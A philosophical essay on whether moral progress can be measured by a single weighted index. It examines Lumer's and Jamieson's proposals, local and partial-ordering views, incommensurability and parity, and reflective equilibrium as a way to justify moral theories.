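Take again the country whose government confiscates a minority's land, so that nine-tenths of the people rise from 6 to 6.5 and the rest fall to 3. The table compares the average before and after under three ways of counting a person whose well-being is x. The second and third both give priority to the worse off, and the third gives more:

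| Value of well-being x | Before | After | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 6.00 | 6.15 | better |
| Square root of x | 2.449 | 2.468 | better |
| −1/x | −0.167 | −0.172 | worse |

Lumer, who doesn't use these particular formulas, would set the amount of priority by how much more strongly people respond to misery than to happiness. Whether the confiscation was moral progress could therefore depend on a psychological measurement. If people were only slightly more moved by misery, the confiscation would count as an improvement. A Kantian would object that the minority's rights don't depend on other people's feelings.

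This standard can at least settle cases that a list of values can't. Lumer complains that Jamieson's index has no weights, so it can't be used to judge whether a society has progressed if it reduces poverty while intensifying slavery. Lumer's own standard would compare the gains and losses in well-being. But anyone applying it would have to approve of the extra slavery if enough poor people gained enough from it, and many people would take that as a reason to reject the standard.

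Lumer expects such disagreement. He admits that any coherent moral theory will come out as the most advanced by its own standards, and he finds this embarrassing but unavoidable. He would choose between theories by the strength of their justification. Jamieson also thinks that defending an index means comparing theories, but he would count a theory's intrinsic plausibility in its favour. Lumer regards appeals to moral intuition as a refusal to give reasons.

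## Doing without a single index

In Lumer's case, a society reduces poverty while intensifying slavery. One possible answer is that the society has improved in one respect and got worse in another, and that there is no overall verdict to give. Philosophers who answer this way give up the single index and judge progress separately in each area of life. Many now lean in this direction, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an emerging consensus on a modest idea of progress as merely possible, open-ended, local and non-linear.

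### Progress in one area at a time

In *The Idea of Moral Progress* (1999), the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams argues that we can recognise a particular instance of progress without showing that all our beliefs and practices are moving in the same direction, because such changes occur in "reasonably circumscribed domains of concern" (quoted in Musschenga and Meynen). On her account, people's moral beliefs improve when they gain a deeper grasp of concepts they already have, and their practices improve when they live by the new understanding or build it into their institutions. For example, men who believed in equality among citizens came to see that nothing in the idea confined it to men, and later changed the voting laws to match.

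Hermann (2019), in *The dynamics of moral progress*, agrees that progress is always local but thinks this account gives too much weight to reasoning. She argues that beliefs and institutions change together, and that progress comes mainly from changes in people's economic circumstances and in what they are able to know. If she is right, paid work outside the home may have done as much for women's equality as reflection on what equality means.

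Neither account of the causes tells us how to distinguish a deeper understanding from a merely different one. A libertarian may think he understands property better than his neighbours because he sees that taxation takes it without consent. A socialist may think the same of herself because she sees that property exists only through rules the public enforces. Both apply an old concept to new cases, and we need a further standard to say which has made progress.

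### Several types of progress

Buchanan and Powell think Moody-Adams has described only one type of progress. They list ten, including better compliance with valid moral norms, better motives, better reasoning and better understandings of justice and of the virtues. Honour, for instance, once required a man to answer insults with violence, but many people now connect it with integrity and a reluctance to fight. Here the idea itself has changed, rather than being applied to more people.

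Buchanan and Powell also count entirely new concepts as moral progress, such as sexual harassment, which gave victims a way to explain what was wrong with how men treated them. Moody-Adams denies that moral progress ever involves new concepts. Buchanan and Powell object that she would need a test for when two people have the same concept to support this. The example shows that such a test would be hard to find. American courts came to treat sexual harassment as a form of sex discrimination, so we could call it a new concept or a deeper understanding of an old one, and the choice hardly affects whether we judge that a country has improved.

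A list of ten types of moral progress doesn't rule out a single index. A factory can improve through cheaper materials, better training or a new product, and its owner can still measure all three by profit. A utilitarian could measure all ten types of moral progress by happiness. Buchanan and Powell reply that no utilitarian has yet derived every aspect of morality from the principle of utility, and that no Kantian has done so from Kantian principles. They also call their list provisional, and suspect that better concepts count as moral progress only when they lead to better conduct, motives or virtues.

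Their reply works against someone who claims to have a unified theory of morality. But the builder of an index can accept several basic values, with no common source, and still give each a weight. The index would fail if no weights could compare a particular gain with a particular loss. Buchanan and Powell think such cases may exist, so they make only local judgements about the improvements they discuss. They don't infer that the world as a whole is morally better than it was.

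### When the sum can be done

Kitcher takes a position in between. In a passage from *The Ethical Project* that Musschenga and Meynen quote, he considers judging a change by adding up the weights of its progressive aspects and subtracting the weights of its regressive ones. He thinks this is sometimes possible, but that in other cases there is no common scale and there are no determinate weights.

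Someone who can say no more than that liberty's weight lies between 0.3 and 0.8 can't do this sum for the imaginary country, where the result is positive only above 4/9. But suppose liberty had risen by the same 50 points and solidarity had fallen by only 10. With w for the weight of liberty, the net change would be

50w − 10(1 − w) = 60w − 10,

which is positive for every weight above 1/6, so the same person could confidently call the change progress. So a sum may have a definite sign even when the weights are vague, and Kitcher's "sometimes" may cover more cases than his talk of determinate weights suggests.

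Kitcher doubts that anyone can calculate the total for very large changes, such as the shift from "Primitive life to Civilized life", but he doesn't think this leaves us unsure how to go on from where we are. In *A method for moral progress*, Kitcher (2022) sums up his view that progress needs no final goal as "progress from rather than progress to". An index doesn't need a final goal either, since its builder only has to compare two states. Kitcher's doubts about weights are a much more serious problem for the builder than his rejection of a final goal.

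### Three senses of incommensurability

Philosophers who say that two values are incommensurable may mean any of three things, which Musschenga and Meynen distinguish.

Mixed gains and losses may make an overall comparison impossible. Musschenga and Meynen's example is modernisation, which some writers say has brought both gains and losses in freedom. Andersson objects in *Jumping the Hurdles of Moral Progress* that gains and losses alone don't make two states incomparable. A badminton player may improve, get tendonitis, play worse for a while and recover, and we can still compare her skill now with her skill when she started. Comparison is harder when freedom has several parts. Suppose a government ends censorship of the press and bans a minority's religious services. If nothing in the idea of freedom determines how much free speech counts against free worship, the country may be neither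 more nor less free than before, nor equally free.

A single number can't represent this kind of incomparability. Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so any pair of scores would imply a comparison that doesn't exist.

In the second sense, a gain in one value can't make up for a loss in another. Many people think this about human life and money. If a government scraps mine safety rules, and incomes rise while more miners die, they will say that no increase in income could compensate for the deaths. They can still rank the situations before and after the change by comparing lives first, and income only when the loss of life is the same. They can also express this ranking as a single number. If the index's builder rounds both scores to whole numbers from 0 to 99 and writes the score for lives first, a situation with 62 for lives and 35 for income gets 6235, which ranks below the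 6300 for a situation with 63 for lives and 0 for income.

This works only if one value has priority. If no gain in either liberty or solidarity could make up for a loss of the other, neither can come first. Andersson suspects that the inability to substitute one value for another usually has the same source as incomparability: nothing determines how the values combine. He also notes that a loss without a substitute may still be worth accepting. A day with his family may be better than a day alone, even though it doesn't replace what he would have valued about being alone.

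In the third sense, two values lack a common unit of measurement, as pleasure and fairness do. For example, a theatre that always gave its best seats to the owner's friends might start allocating them by lottery. If the friends were the keenest theatregoers, the audience as a whole would enjoy the plays slightly less, but the seats would be allocated more fairly. We may reasonably judge that the change was for the better, even though nobody knows how many units of pleasure equal one unit of fairness.

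Andersson points out that an ordinal scale, which gives only the order of the states, is enough to say whether there has been progress. To say how much, we need a cardinal scale, on which distances are meaningful. So the lack of a common unit doesn't prevent us from ranking all the states and recording the ranking in numbers. But if scores of 1, 2 and 3 record the ranking correctly, so do 1, 2 and 50, so we can't use the scores to show that the second improvement was larger than the first.

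### Better in what respect?

The philosopher Ruth Chang, whom Andersson quotes, holds that one thing can be better than another only in some respect, which she calls a covering value. Mozart can't simply be better than Michelangelo, but he might be better with respect to creativity or chess. If this is right, "the country is better now than in 1900" is incomplete until someone adds a respect, such as liberty or moral goodness overall.

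Defenders of a single index can accept this and choose overall moral goodness as the covering value. But naming a covering value doesn't determine how liberty and solidarity contribute to it, so the defenders still need the weights.

Andersson recommends asking more specific questions. If we can't tell whether a country has become freer, we can ask whether it has made progress in personal freedom. This often gives an answer, but it also lets people choose the question that gives the answer they want. Suppose a state replaces flogging with much longer prison sentences. It has made progress on corporal punishment, but its record on punishment in general is mixed. A minister could truthfully report only the progress, and voters still wouldn't know whether the state treats offenders better overall than before.

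Rønnow-Rasmussen (2016), in *On Locating Value in Making Moral Progress*, raises a further difficulty for Chang. Suppose you could spend your salary on an expensive hobby or give some of it to charity. Giving is better with respect to your moral progress, and the hobby with respect to your enjoyment. To compare the options without favouring either kind of value from the start, you need a third, neutral covering value, and there may not be one. He tentatively concludes that if you think neither what is good nor what is good for you can be reduced to the other, you must sometimes decide between options rather than compare them.

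People building an index face a similar problem when they choose a covering value. Choosing well-being favours utilitarians, and choosing respect for persons favours Kantians. "Moral goodness" favours neither, but only because each side can interpret it differently.

### On a par

Chang thinks two things can be comparable even if neither is better and they aren't equal. They may instead be on a par. Rønnow-Rasmussen illustrates this with Eve, who has overcome her prejudices in recent years, and Charlie, who has become very compassionate. It may seem that neither has made more moral progress. If they had made exactly equal progress, an Eve who was slightly less prejudiced would have to be ahead of Charlie. But that conclusion seems unwarranted, so Eve and Charlie weren't equal.

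The same reasoning applies to the imaginary country. If liberty has a weight of exactly 4/9, the country gets the same score, about 56.7, in 1900 and 2000. If its liberty score in 2000 had been 91 instead of 90, the index would have shown progress. Someone who finds the two periods very different but roughly as good as each other is unlikely to think that one extra point of liberty would make 2000 better. Changing the weight would not avoid this problem, because one period would then score higher even without the extra point.

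The argument about Eve and Charlie shows only that they aren't equal. They might still be incomparable, so Chang needs another argument to show that they are on a par. Applied to the country, this argument starts with a hypothetical version of the country in 2000 that has a liberty score of 40 and a solidarity score of 30. It is clearly worse than the country in 1900, which had the same liberty and more solidarity. Its liberty score then rises one point at a time to 90. Chang thinks that such a small change in one value can't make two comparable states incomparable. If so, the states are still comparable after fifty steps.

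This resembles the old argument that there are no heaps, because removing one grain of sand never turns a heap into something else. Perhaps comparability also fades gradually. Parity is still an attractive description of many choices, since people can usually say a lot about the merits of each option even when they can't call either one better. But an index that gives every state one score can't represent parity any better than incomparability, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

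### What a partial ordering can do

Jamieson needs only a partial ordering for claims of progress, and this is more useful than it may sound. Suppose the imaginary country has a luckier neighbour, with these scores:

| Year | Liberty | Solidarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 40 | 70 |
| 1950 | 60 | 80 |
| 2000 | 90 | 75 |

Without weights, we can say that the neighbour made progress from 1900 to 1950, because both scores rose. We can't rank 2000 against 1950, but both scores were higher in 2000 than in 1900, so the neighbour made progress over the century as a whole.

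Jamieson also concedes in a note that progress along one dimension is easier to understand than claims about higher and lower moralities. He remarks that anyone who suggests morality was more advanced in fifth-century BC Athens than in fifteenth-century Peru has "some explaining to do". It would be much clearer to say that a country's courts use torture less than they did a century ago.

A related distinction, between overall progress and progress in one respect, may explain why people so often talk past each other about moral progress. Rønnow-Rasmussen observes that someone who has made moral progress since adolescence is morally better than his teenage self only if the progress was overall. If he has become more honest but less kind, he has made progress in one respect, which doesn't settle whether he is a better person. Similarly, one historian may call the twentieth century progressive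 because women gained the vote, and another may deny it because of the death camps, when they disagree only about which kind of claim they are making.

Rønnow-Rasmussen also distinguishes making more progress from being better. A country that rises from 20 to 50 on some index has made more progress than one that rises from 80 to 85, but it is still behind. We can compare their progress this way only if the distances between scores mean something, so we usually can't tell from a partial ordering which of two countries has progressed more.

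### Do local judgements avoid the problem?

Judging whether one area of life has improved still requires moral assumptions. Buchanan and Powell describe an improvement as a change to a state that conforms better to "valid moral norms" or better realises "sound moral values". To apply this description even to a single law, we need a view about which norms are valid. A libertarian and a socialist disagree about taxation as much as they do about society as a whole.

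Judging a single change can require far fewer moral premises, though. We can welcome the abolition of flogging, on its own, with little more than the premise that it is bad to cause people unnecessary pain. Utilitarians, Kantians and care ethicists all accept this, so the judgement easily passes the shared-premise test. An overall verdict on the penal system would also require views about deterrence, desert and the value of years spent in freedom.

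Confining ourselves to one area does not always help either. A Dutch law that took effect in 2002 allows doctors, under strict conditions, to end the lives of patients who ask them to. Care of the dying is a well-defined area, but people who care about both self-determination and the protection of life may disagree about whether the law was progress, for the same reason that they disagree about liberty and solidarity. A local view makes these conflicts less frequent, but some of the most disputed ones occur within a single area.

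### What is lost without an overall verdict

Musschenga and Meynen imagine a Latin American government that moves a cultural group out of the Amazon rainforest to make way for gold mines or oil wells. Welfare rises in the country as a whole, but a unique way of life disappears. Philosophers who make only local judgements can report the gain and the loss, but perhaps cannot say whether the country is better overall.

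They can still condemn the government's decision without an index, because forcing people off their land to get at the gold may violate their rights however the two states compare. The lack of a verdict matters more when nobody has done anything wrong. If young people freely leave their villages, and the villages slowly die while the young enjoy their independence, a local view may not settle whether the country has become morally better.

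Local judgements can also mislead when one change follows another. Suppose the imaginary country moves from liberty 40 and solidarity 70 to liberty 90 and solidarity 30, and later to liberty 39 and solidarity 69. The first change was progress in liberty and the second was progress in solidarity, but the country ended up slightly worse on both values than when it started. A partial ordering is enough to show this decline, as long as we compare the last state with the first and not just with the one before it.

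Defenders of the local view also make some overall judgements. Buchanan and Powell say that a change may still count as progress, all things considered, even if achieving it did significant moral harm. Anyone who says this of American abolition has compared the freedom gained with the deaths in the Civil War.

### People have to choose anyway

Defenders of a single index can take this point further. A minister may be able to afford either to make prisons less violent or to fund visits to isolated old people, but not both. Each would be local progress. When she chooses one, she seems to treat it as more important, and an index would only make her weights explicit.

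But one choice reveals very little about weights. A person who prefers the imaginary country in 2000 to the same country in 1900 shows, at most, that she gives liberty a weight above 4/9. Further choices might narrow the range, but only if they are consistent with one another. She might also have chosen without ranking the options. If she thought the reforms were on a par, she could sensibly have drawn lots, followed a public vote or started with the prisons because the prisoners had waited longer.

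Musschenga and Meynen point out that the Dutch can't decide to live as their ancestors did in the sixteenth century. Even if they admired the morality of that period, they couldn't adopt it today, because it belonged with a different economy and technology. So the need to choose between ways of life gives no reason to rank the modern Netherlands against its distant past.

The argument is stronger for choices about the future. People in the Amazon might have to decide whether to accept a road that would bring a clinic and a school but end much of their way of life. They can't have the clinic without the rest, so they have to consider the package as a whole. If they discuss it carefully and agree to the road, it seems natural to say that they have weighed the gains against the losses, even though they never assigned numbers.

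But people can weigh things without giving them the right weights. The British Parliament's decision to compensate slave owners is some evidence of how much weight it gave to property, but not of how much weight property deserved.

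## Whether plausibility and fewer defects can justify a theory

Anyone who thinks Parliament gave property too much weight needs a reason, and Jamieson expects such reasons to lead back to a moral theory. He would defend the theory by arguing that it is plausible in itself and has fewer and less severe defects than its rivals.

The two parts of this defence overlap. In *Outline of the Dual Value Theory*, DeGrazia and Millum (2021) set out a moral theory meant for bioethics and the rest of life. They call the principle that it is wrong to harm others without sufficient justification "so deeply plausible as to require no justification". They add that we could reject any theory just because it denied that harming others tends to be wrong. So the same judgement can make one theory plausible and its rival defective. Some defects, such as contradictions, don't depend on anyone's moral judgement.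 But an unacceptable verdict is a defect only if the judgement against it is credible, and many of the defects moral philosophers argue about are of this kind.

### What "plausible" could mean

A philosopher who says it is intrinsically plausible that anyone's suffering is bad may mean that the claim is self-evident, so that anyone who properly understands it can see that it is true. She may mean that it is a considered judgement, which she still accepts when she has thought calmly, knows the relevant facts and has nothing to gain from the answer. Or she may mean only that it has some initial credibility, as a witness's story deserves some trust before anyone has checked it against other evidence.

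Jamieson doesn't say whether by plausibility he means self-evidence, considered judgement or initial credibility. A self-evident claim needs no further support, but a considered judgement does, because a careful person can still be wrong. Initial credibility is weaker still, since later evidence may cancel it. Jamieson compares theories with their rivals and never speaks of certainty, so one of the two weaker meanings fits his argument better.

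### Sidgwick's tests

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, gave demanding tests for self-evidence. A proposition that seems self-evident has the highest certainty we can attain if it meets four conditions:

1. Its terms are clear and precise.
2. It still seems self-evident after careful reflection.
3. It is consistent with the other propositions we accept as self-evident.
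4. Nobody denies it whom we have as little reason to suspect of error as ourselves.

The second condition is needed because many things seem obvious only out of habit. Sidgwick noted that members of polite society often see what is polite as clearly as what is right, although custom alone determines what is polite. Some of our moral rules may also seem obvious only because we are used to them.

Sidgwick concluded that the rules of ordinary morality generally fail his tests. Nearly everyone accepts them while they are vague, but the agreement disappears when we make them precise. For example, nearly everyone agrees that people should keep their promises, but far fewer agree about a promise that has become ruinous to keep, or one made to someone who has since died. Abstract entries in an index, such as liberty, have the same problem.

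Sidgwick had more confidence in some abstract principles, including that one individual's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe. Even this principle has difficulty meeting the fourth condition, because a brutal perfectionist denies it. Sidgwick thought that if someone disagrees with us and we have no more reason to suspect them of error than ourselves, we should be neutral between the two judgements, at least for a time.

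Jamieson asks for much less than certainty, so he could treat the tests as matters of degree. One theory would then be more plausible than another if its principles were clearer, more stable under reflection, more consistent and less disputed. This seems to me the best use of the tests, but they can conflict. A precise principle, for example, is clearer than a vague one but often more disputed.

### Reflective equilibrium

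Scholars disagree about how Sidgwick defended utilitarianism. As Skelton (2010) explains in *Henry Sidgwick's Moral Epistemology*, Rawls thought Sidgwick relied on showing that utilitarianism fits common-sense morality better than its competitors, while Peter Singer thinks he relied on self-evident propositions. Rawls's reading makes Sidgwick an early user of Rawls's own method, reflective equilibrium, in which we adjust principles and considered judgements to each other until they agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes this method as dominant in moral and political philosophy.

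Suppose a woman believes that slavery is always wrong and that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. She then imagines a society in which slavery makes people happier overall. She can give up her judgement about slavery, change her principle, or argue that no such society could exist. If she changes the principle so that nobody may ever override a person's rights, it would forbid quarantines that restrict people's movement to stop an epidemic, even if she thinks they are justified. She may then decide that rights can give way when the danger is great enough. She keeps making such revisions until her principles match what she believes on reflection.

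DeGrazia and Millum use the method on similar cases. They would allow some quarantines but forbid a medical experiment that put young children at high risk of death without benefiting them, however valuable the results. In each case they choose the verdict that belongs to the "more plausible and coherent" set of norms. Their verdicts seem right to me, but a utilitarian who would permit the experiment if it saved enough lives could defend her choice in the same words.

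In narrow reflective equilibrium, people do little more than tidy up the judgements they started with. Rawls and the philosopher Norman Daniels preferred a wide version. Rettig, in *Reflective Equilibrium*, quotes Daniels's definition, in which a person tries to make her considered moral judgements, moral principles and relevant background theories cohere. The background theories might concern psychology, economics or what it is to be a person. She also has to consider rival principles and the arguments for them, and may end up rejecting any belief she began with.

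### Does the method only organise prejudice?

The philosopher Richard Brandt objected that nobody had given a reason to think that the moral beliefs we start with are more credible when we hold them more strongly. If they aren't, making those beliefs coherent may only make their errors consistent. Lenman (2015) recalls in *Scepticism about Intuition* that R. M. Hare, another critic of Rawls, dismissed the reliance on moral intuitions as "argument from received opinion".

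Rawls partly guarded against this by counting a judgement as considered only if the person making it was reasonably well informed, wasn't frightened or upset, and didn't stand to gain or lose by the answer. These conditions would exclude a slave trader's opinion of the slave trade, but they might admit the opinion of a country schoolmaster in 1750 who had no money in the trade, had thought about it calmly and saw nothing wrong with it.

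Wide reflective equilibrium would require much more of the schoolmaster. He would have to consider what enslaved people said about their lives, the evidence against his beliefs about race, and the arguments of the Quakers. If he did this honestly, he would probably change his mind, and his new view would be more credible than the old one. But the method doesn't guarantee that he would. Its defenders consider someone who starts with an unshakeable belief that killing at random is morally required and still holds it at the end. They compare him to a scientist who won't give up creationism, and whose conclusions are unreasonable although he seems to follow scientific procedure. The comparison is fair, but in making it they concede that following the procedure isn't enough to make a conclusion reasonable.

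A stricter filter at the start could exclude unjustified moral beliefs only if we already knew which ones they were. Even Rawls's rule that we may discard judgements in which we have little confidence can leave us with worse starting beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person with far-right commitments who is hesitantly attracted to equality and liberty. The rule would remove the hesitant judgements and keep the extreme ones. *Reflective equilibrium is enough* argues that the method needs no such filter.

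With or without a filter, some of the starting points must deserve trust. Baumberger and Brun build this into the method by requiring that enough of a person's final commitments have some credibility independent of their coherence. The requirement is sensible, but it doesn't answer Brandt's question about where that credibility comes from.

Hare thought we could do without moral intuitions and rely on "logic and the facts". Lenman doubts this would get us far, and the brutal perfectionist helps to show why. If he sincerely accepts that others may sacrifice him too for the sake of great art, he needn't contradict himself or get any fact wrong. To reject his view, we have to judge that his ideal doesn't justify the misery it causes. Brandt is right that this judgement lacks independent proof, but a method that forbade such judgements would leave us unable to criticise the perfectionist.

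Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, objects to both the narrow and wide versions of reflective equilibrium. He thinks the narrow version is too conservative, because our intuitions about abortion or suicide, for example, may simply be left over from centuries of Christian teaching. The wide version allows us to reject all our ordinary moral beliefs, but he thinks this makes it "close to vacuous", since any argument can count as part of the method. T. M. Scanlon largely accepts the charge of vacuity but denies that it is a serious problem. He thinks that, using the method, we still cannot decide in advance to exempt any class of judgements from scrutiny or to exclude any class of considered judgements.

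Scanlon's reply saves reflective equilibrium as a method but makes it less useful to Jamieson as an argument. If the method admits every relevant consideration, then to say that a theory survives it is only to say that the considerations, taken together, favour the theory. We still need to know what those considerations are. McPherson goes further in *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium*, arguing that Rawls's method can't do what philosophers want a moral methodology to do.

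### When careful people disagree

A utilitarian and a Kantian could study each other's work for thirty years, both be well informed and fair-minded, and still hold opposing but coherent positions. If equally careful use of the method can lead to either theory, the method seems unable to show which is better.

When two people reach different equilibria, Scanlon recommends looking for where they diverged. They may have started with different judgements, considered different principles, or revised different beliefs when a conflict arose. Each can then ask whether the other made a better choice at that point. Scanlon denies that we must regard people's conclusions as justified just because they searched for equilibrium conscientiously. If we find no fault with either path, he says, we can judge the two views equally justified, which is itself an objective judgement.

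This answers the charge of relativism, but it doesn't tell the utilitarian how confident to be. Suppose the imaginary reader who was 80 per cent confident that the values on Jamieson's list count meets a perfectionist who seems just as careful and informed but is only 40 per cent confident. If she finds no reason to trust herself more than him and splits the difference, she ends up at 60 per cent. Averaging is only one possible response. If she discovers that his argument depends on a false claim about Greek history, for instance, she needn't move as far. But she can't treat his disagreement as proof that he is less reliable.

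There is also evidence that careful people's judgements depend on things they would consider irrelevant. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2015) found that the order and wording of moral problems affected professional philosophers' answers. Neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect.

Lenman discusses such effects using a scene from the television comedy *Yes, Prime Minister*. A senior civil servant gets a junior colleague to support compulsory national service by first asking him about teenage crime and lack of discipline, then gets him to oppose it by asking about war and teaching young people to kill. Lenman replies that the colleague has learned that his opinion isn't yet a considered judgement, because it doesn't survive scrutiny. This reply works for someone new to the question, but less well for the philosophers in the experiment, who had presumably scrutinised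 such problems before. They could still take precautions, such as considering cases in more than one order and giving less weight to answers that change.

### Explaining intuitions away

Singer has another reason to distrust intuitions. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people think it right to throw a switch that sends the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. But most also think it wrong to save the five by pushing a large stranger off a footbridge into the trolley's path.

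The psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered such cases. Areas associated with emotion were more active when the harm was close and personal, as on the footbridge. The minority who approved of a personal harm that saved more lives also took longer to answer than those who rejected it. Singer's explanation is that our ancestors lived in small groups where people could hurt one another only at close range, so we evolved a strong reaction to pushing and hitting but none to throwing switches. He thinks this difference has no moral significance. If he is right, telling us to push the stranger doesn't count as a defect in utilitarianism, and the theory has one fewer defect than it seemed to have.

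Singer describes the results as preliminary and accepts that brain scans alone can't prove a moral view right or wrong. Lenman, drawing partly on the philosopher Selim Berker, sees a bigger problem with the argument. To dismiss the reaction, we have to judge that physical closeness is morally irrelevant, which is also a moral intuition, though probably a sound one. Singer suggests that his own starting points differ because they are rational and not explained by evolution. But evolution may also explain concern for strangers. If our ancestors seldom met outsiders, general sympathy for other people could have done them little harm and evolved more easily than selective sympathy.

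An evolutionary explanation needn't discredit what it explains, either. Parents may love their children because of evolution, and few would think less of that love on learning this. Debunking works well when we already agree that the cause of a judgement is irrelevant. Lenman contrasts cases like parental love with an experiment in which Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised people to feel disgust at the word "often". Someone who condemned a man for often giving to charity should withdraw the judgement on learning about the hypnosis, since nobody thinks the word matters morally.

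Singer's explanation also covers only some objections to utilitarianism. One of the most famous comes from the philosopher H. J. McCloskey, who imagined a sheriff framing an innocent man to stop a mob from lynching half a dozen others. The sheriff could do this with a false statement and a signature, so a dislike of violence at close range doesn't explain why framing him seems wrong.

Some philosophers, including Sharon Street, make an evolutionary argument against all objective moral truth, and this argument threatens utilitarian judgements as much as Kantian ones. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) draw on Sidgwick to answer Street and defend impartiality. Tersman (2018) reviews the debate and finds no decisive objection to reflective equilibrium, and Sandberg and Juth (2011) also defend the method against Singer.

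Street's argument is less of a problem for Jamieson than for a realist because he rejects moral realism and so needn't explain how evolution led us to moral facts. But rejecting realism also makes it harder for him to answer a brutal perfectionist whose beliefs are coherent and well informed. A realist can at least say that the perfectionist has missed a fact, whereas Jamieson has to find the fault in the perfectionist's theory itself, by comparing its infirmities with those of other theories.

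### Counting defects

Suppose theory X has one severe defect and theory Y has three mild ones. To compare them, we need to know how many mild defects are as bad as one severe defect. In the table, each mild defect counts as 1 and the theory with the lower total ranks higher.

| Value of a severe defect | Theory X | Theory Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | X |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | tie |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | Y |

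Jamieson's phrase "fewer and less severe" gives a clear answer only when one theory does better on one count and no worse on the other. Here X has fewer defects and Y has less severe ones, so ranking them requires a scale that weighs the number of defects against their severity.

We also have to decide what counts as one defect. Critics say that utilitarians would have to approve of framing an innocent man, killing one patient to provide organs for five, and confiscating a minority's land if the majority gained enough. These could be three separate defects, or three examples of one defect, which is that the theory lets gains to some people outweigh a grave wrong to others. If Y's three mild defects also came from a single source and we counted them as one, Y would win even if a severe defect were worth only 2.

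People may not even agree that something is a defect. Bernard Williams imagined a botanist who comes upon twenty innocent people about to be shot and learns that if he shoots one of them himself, the other nineteen will go free. Williams objected that utilitarians can't explain why the decision is so difficult, though he didn't say that shooting would necessarily be wrong. A utilitarian may not think that a moral theory needs to explain this. Similarly, many people object that consequentialism requires too much of us, such as giving away most of our income. *Intuitions and the Demands of Consequentialism* argues that a consequentialist can't dismiss this objection just by giving intuitions a smaller role than her opponent does. She needs a compelling reason for doing so, or she begs the question.

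#### A utilitarian defect and a Kantian defect

To see whether we could set the scale of severity without favouring a theory, we can compare a utilitarian defect, McCloskey's sheriff, with a Kantian one, the treatment of animals. DeGrazia and Millum note that Kantians and most other prominent deontologists usually extend equal consideration only to human beings. DeGrazia and Millum themselves extend it to every being that can feel, and conclude that factory farming is indefensible.

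A Kantian will probably think the sheriff's case is much more serious than the problem about animals. To the Kantian, the sheriff uses a man merely as a means, and a theory that permits this fails at a moral theory's main purpose. She may consider the problem about animals mild, because she can still condemn cruelty for making people callous towards one another. A utilitarian will probably think that ignoring the suffering of billions of animals every year is a far worse mistake. To her, framing one man to save six is a terrible choice in a rare situation, and real sheriffs should refuse because such plots tend to be discovered.

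Measuring a theory by the amount of harm that would result if people followed it is less neutral than it appears, because it requires adding up harms across individuals, as utilitarians do, and deciding whether harm to animals counts in full.

We could instead ask how many careful people reject each verdict, and how confidently. This doesn't require a theory, but it brings back Brandt's worry that confident beliefs may not be credible. In a country where nearly everyone eats meat, for example, most people might rate the Kantian defect as trivial.

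A third scale is how much of the theory we would have to change to remove the defect. A Kantian might extend equal consideration to animals and keep most of her account of duty, whereas a utilitarian who forbade framing the innocent whatever the consequences would have given up the central idea of classical utilitarianism. On this scale, the Kantian's defect is the smaller of the two. But the scale measures how easily a theory could be improved rather than how bad it is now, and people who follow a theory with an easily corrected error may do terrible things until someone corrects it.

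I don't see how to set a scale that both sides would have to accept. But Jamieson may not need to, because he only has to compare the theories in his range with those outside it, and some of these comparisons hold on any reasonable scale. For example, if another theory had two severe defects and four mild ones, X would beat it however many mild defects a severe one was worth.

The brutal perfectionist may be in this position. His theory could justify great suffering, most careful people reject that verdict, and he can't abandon it without abandoning what makes his theory brutal. So he does badly on all three scales. He can answer that each scale assumes that ordinary people's suffering or opinions matter more than they do. Jamieson's comparison would then be robust among people who accept a scale of this kind, but it wouldn't be neutral between them and the perfectionist.

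### The best of a bad lot

The theory with the fewest and mildest defects might still be a poor one. Comparing theories can only identify the best of those we have considered, and philosophers may not yet have thought of a good one. Someone who gives three theories probabilities of 10, 8 and 5 per cent and adopts the first has chosen sensibly but is still very likely wrong.

Rawls admitted that ideally we would consider every plausible principle and every argument for it, but that in practice he compared his theory of justice with a few familiar alternatives. He claimed only that this brought him nearer to the ideal.

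Defending a range of theories gives Jamieson some protection. The imaginary reader reached her 80 per cent by dividing all her confidence among existing theories. Suppose she now reserves 40 per cent for theories that nobody has proposed and reduces the others in proportion. The existing theories that support the list then have a combined share of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If q is the share of the reserved confidence that belongs to theories supporting the list, her total is

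0.48 + 0.4q.

This is above one half if q is more than 0.05. If half of the reserved confidence belongs to supporting theories, the total is 0.68. She can't calculate q, but she has some reason to think it isn't tiny, since she would be reluctant to accept any new theory that had no place for ending slavery or reducing poverty. The objection is much more damaging to someone who wants to base an index on a single theory.

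Jamieson's appeal to intrinsic plausibility also helps a little, because a theory's plausibility need not be judged only against its rivals. If every available theory seemed implausible on reflection, the least defective one would still fail that part of his test, and the right response would be to keep looking.

### Circular or only fallible?

Jamieson wants theories to support an index that includes the end of slavery, but we judge those theories partly by whether they condemn slavery. This looks circular, and whether the circularity is vicious depends on what else supports the theories.

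Daniels required background theories to have some support independent of the judgements that the principles already match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who thinks that nobody should be very badly off. He defends a principle that says so partly by claiming that people are never responsible for their choices, but his only reason for the claim is that he thinks nobody should be very badly off. This background theory adds no support for his principle, though it would if he had separate evidence about free will.

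The same distinction applies to an index. A theory whose only merit was that it condemned slavery couldn't strengthen the case for including slavery. But suppose we accept a theory because its claim that suffering is bad, whoever suffers, explains why it is wrong to torture people, neglect children and abandon the sick. If the theory implies that the suffering of pigs matters, it gives us a reason to include animals in the index that doesn't depend on what we already thought about animals. So theories are most useful for disputed entries, where judgements about other cases can support including them.

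*The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* describes the method as balancing coherence with a "fallibilist foundationalism", in which some judgements carry weight from the start although any of them may turn out to be false. If this is right, the method is fallible but not viciously circular. I think this is correct, provided we admit that the method can't itself establish the initial weight of those judgements.

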